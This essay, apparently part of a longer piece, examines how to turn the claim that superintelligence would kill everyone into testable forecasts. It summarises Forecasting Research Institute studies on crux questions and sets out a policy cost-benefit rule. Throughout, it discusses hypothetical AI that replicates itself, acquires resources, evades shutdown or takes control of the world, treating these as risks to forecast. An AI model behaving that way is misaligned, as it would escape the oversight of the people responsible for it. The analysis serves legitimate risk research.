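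An inspector can check all three features before anyone knows whether the AI is dangerous. But a future method might lack one of them and still produce a mind with aims nobody chose, and the claim would not cover that method.

People will still argue about some systems, so the claim needs a rule for boundary cases. An AI designed by another AI could count if its designer has the three features, unless people have verified the new design themselves. A panel of seven could settle any other dispute before the AI goes into use, with each side choosing three members and those six choosing the last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) similarly asks panelists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. A panel stops either side from waiting for the outcome before deciding whether the AI counts, but it makes the claim partly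 a prediction about how the panel will rule.

The institute's definition of AGI is also a useful starting point for a capability threshold. It requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Requiring the AI to outperform the best human team instead would set a threshold closer to superintelligence. But an AI that was brilliant at hacking and biology and poor at law would meet neither threshold, however dangerous it was.

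The claim that AI will "kill us all" has no deadline, and if it came true nobody would be left to check. Changing it to "kill more than half of the people alive within ten years" solves both problems. The new claim is easier to satisfy because it requires fewer deaths, but the deadline also makes it harder to satisfy, since it would be false if the AI waited eleven years.

The next step is to state a probability. "Would" sounds like certainty, so a single harmless superintelligence would refute the original sentence. If the claimant says 90 percent instead, ten peaceful years would count heavily against the claim without refuting it.

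All this evidence would arrive after somebody had built the machine, so the claimant should also make a prediction that can be checked before then. One example is that by the end of 2030 an independent evaluator will find that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose the claimant gives this a 60 percent chance and a rival gives it 10 percent. An onlooker who starts 80 percent confident in the claimant's view should move to 96 percent if the prediction comes true and 64 percent if it doesn't. The claimant could lose support over a failed early prediction even if the main claim is right.

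The rewritten claim reads:

> Suppose a developer deploys an AI that outperforms the best human teams on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. If the AI has the three listed features, there is a 90 percent chance that within the next ten years AI will kill more than half of the people alive. The boundary rule and the panel settle disputes about the features before deployment. There is also a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2030 an independent evaluator will find that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

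Nobody would put this on a book cover. But two people who disagree about it now know what they disagree about.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The early prediction is the hardest part to write, because both sides have to agree that it bears on the later danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find such predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

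The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which they had to summarize each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The researchers turned the best ideas into 33 questions for quick forecasts and asked for longer forecasts on four.

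The median skeptic's estimate of the risk went from 0.1 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 percent to 20 percent. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI.

The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk if the answer to a question turned out to be yes, and if it turned out to be no.

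| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Skeptics: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Does an evaluator find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Do three of five named alignment researchers say their own estimate has halved? | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Do experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
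| Does the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 percent or more? | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Does the United States require tests of AI before deployment? | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. Solving alignment would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but would not change the median skeptic's view. Many skeptics doubted the risk because they thought killing everyone would be very hard, so they would learn more from progress in lethal technology.

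The question about replication and shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined forecast is a 22 percent chance of yes, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, a narrowing of about 1 point. The researchers' measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, puts the expected narrowing slightly higher, at 1.2 points, or about 5 percent of the gap.

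Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the answer were no. A yes would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance. Members of the concerned group disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it.

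### How much early evidence can settle

The effect is small partly because people who are confident in either direction must expect most evidence to leave their estimates roughly unchanged. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent, for example, cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising the estimate to 1 percent, because a one in ten chance of 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

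Loose wording may also have played a part. When people are asked what they would think if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried person may picture a machine defying governments and a skeptic may picture a program that meets the definition on a technicality, so they would be updating on different events.

The 2100 deadline also mattered, because much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by then AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent.

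Later studies found that early evidence would settle some disagreements much better than others. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups gave medians of 20.5 and 18 percent, so observing this would remove most of the disagreement. The same people also forecast extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18 percent and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent, and the gap remained even when they supposed a tenfold acceleration.

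Accuracy on near-term questions has not shown whose forecasts of long-run risk to trust either. In 2022, a larger tournament asked 169 people about several threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the superforecasters or the specialists. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while specialists had given 24.6 percent. The specialists did better on those AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters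 predict 2025 AI progress* likewise found little difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later.

Opinions do change as AI improves. The institute's 2026 survey on timelines repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. But the question was about AI's importance, and people who expect AI to matter as much as electricity can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

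These results suggest that evidence from the next few years can settle much of the disagreement about what AI can do and how fast it will improve, but much less of the disagreement about extinction. The 5 percent figure is an average for a single question and includes the likely case in which nothing surprising happens, so evidence could narrow the gap by more than that. Ten unrelated questions that each removed 5 percent of the remaining gap would together remove about 40 percent. Real questions overlap, so the total would probably be smaller, but the study did not measure how people would respond to several surprises at once.

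### When precision misleads

A precisely worded claim can fail to cover the danger that prompted it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order was substantial evidence about whether governments would intervene, but it left the survey question unresolved because Anthropic had already released both models.

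The 2023 study had a more serious problem of this kind. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. An AI takeover would not count if the AIs ran a booming economy and kept ten million people alive as powerless dependents. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe after shifting some probability to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition. The definition is also exact but impossible to check, since nobody can wait a million years.

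The rewritten claim about superintelligence has similar gaps. It would count against the claim if an AI took permanent control of the world without killing anyone. The claim would not apply to an AI just below the threshold, even if that AI killed everyone. Widening the wording to cover every such case would eventually make it as vague as the original sentence.

A better solution is to keep a core claim and attach several testable versions to it. The core might be that people would probably lose control of any mind that was more capable than humanity and whose aims they could not determine. One version could be about mass death, another about a takeover without deaths, and a third about AIs that are superhuman only at hacking and biology. Each would have its own threshold, deadline and early signs. If one version proved badly worded, researchers could still test the others.

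This arrangement could easily become an excuse for keeping the core claim however many versions fail. To prevent this, the claimant has to say in advance how closely each version is tied to the core claim. If a version has an 80 percent chance of holding when the core claim is true and a 30 percent chance when it is false, its failure should lower someone's confidence in the core claim from 90 percent to 72 percent. If the claimant says that no failure would lower that confidence, then the versions do not test the core claim, and their successes can't count in its favor either.

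### How much proof a policy needs

Many decisions do not depend on the core claim in its strongest form. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, made this point to Rob Bensinger in the exchange over William MacAskill's review of the book. Bensinger had listed claims he thought MIRI and its critics might agree on, such as that AI companies are behaving irresponsibly, that governments should get much more involved and monitor computing power, and that the world might at some point want to slow down. Shlegeris agreed that such weaker claims mattered most for decisions. He complained that the book instead emphasized a much stronger claim, that present trends are overwhelmingly likely to end in everyone's death, and in his view failed to justify it. Bensinger replied that critics who accept the weaker claims should emphasize them too.

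People who disagree about extinction risk often agree about weaker claims. In the institute's 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 43 percent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. In the 2023 study, one of the skeptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

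A simple calculation shows how much proof a policy needs. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, f the fraction of the risk that a policy would remove, and c the policy's cost, the policy is worthwhile when

p > c / (f × H)

In an invented example, the harm is 1,000 units. If monitoring AI chips costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk, it is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 0.5 percent. If a worldwide halt costs 100 units and removes half the risk, it is worthwhile only above 20 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should therefore support monitoring and oppose a halt, while someone who puts it at 25 or 95 percent should prefer either measure to doing nothing. Proving that the risk is 95 percent rather than 25 would be very difficult and would not change whether either measure is worthwhile.

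But the weaker claims do not justify every policy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nothing short of a halt would be enough, which is a claim about how little other measures would achieve. MacAskill acknowledged that a person could consistently put the risk at only 10 percent and believe that only a halt would reduce it, although he knew nobody who held that view. Someone certain of disaster would have no reason to support a halt that governments could not enforce. Choosing between monitoring and a halt therefore requires evidence about what each would accomplish, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden data center. Governments can test this long before anyone builds a superintelligence.
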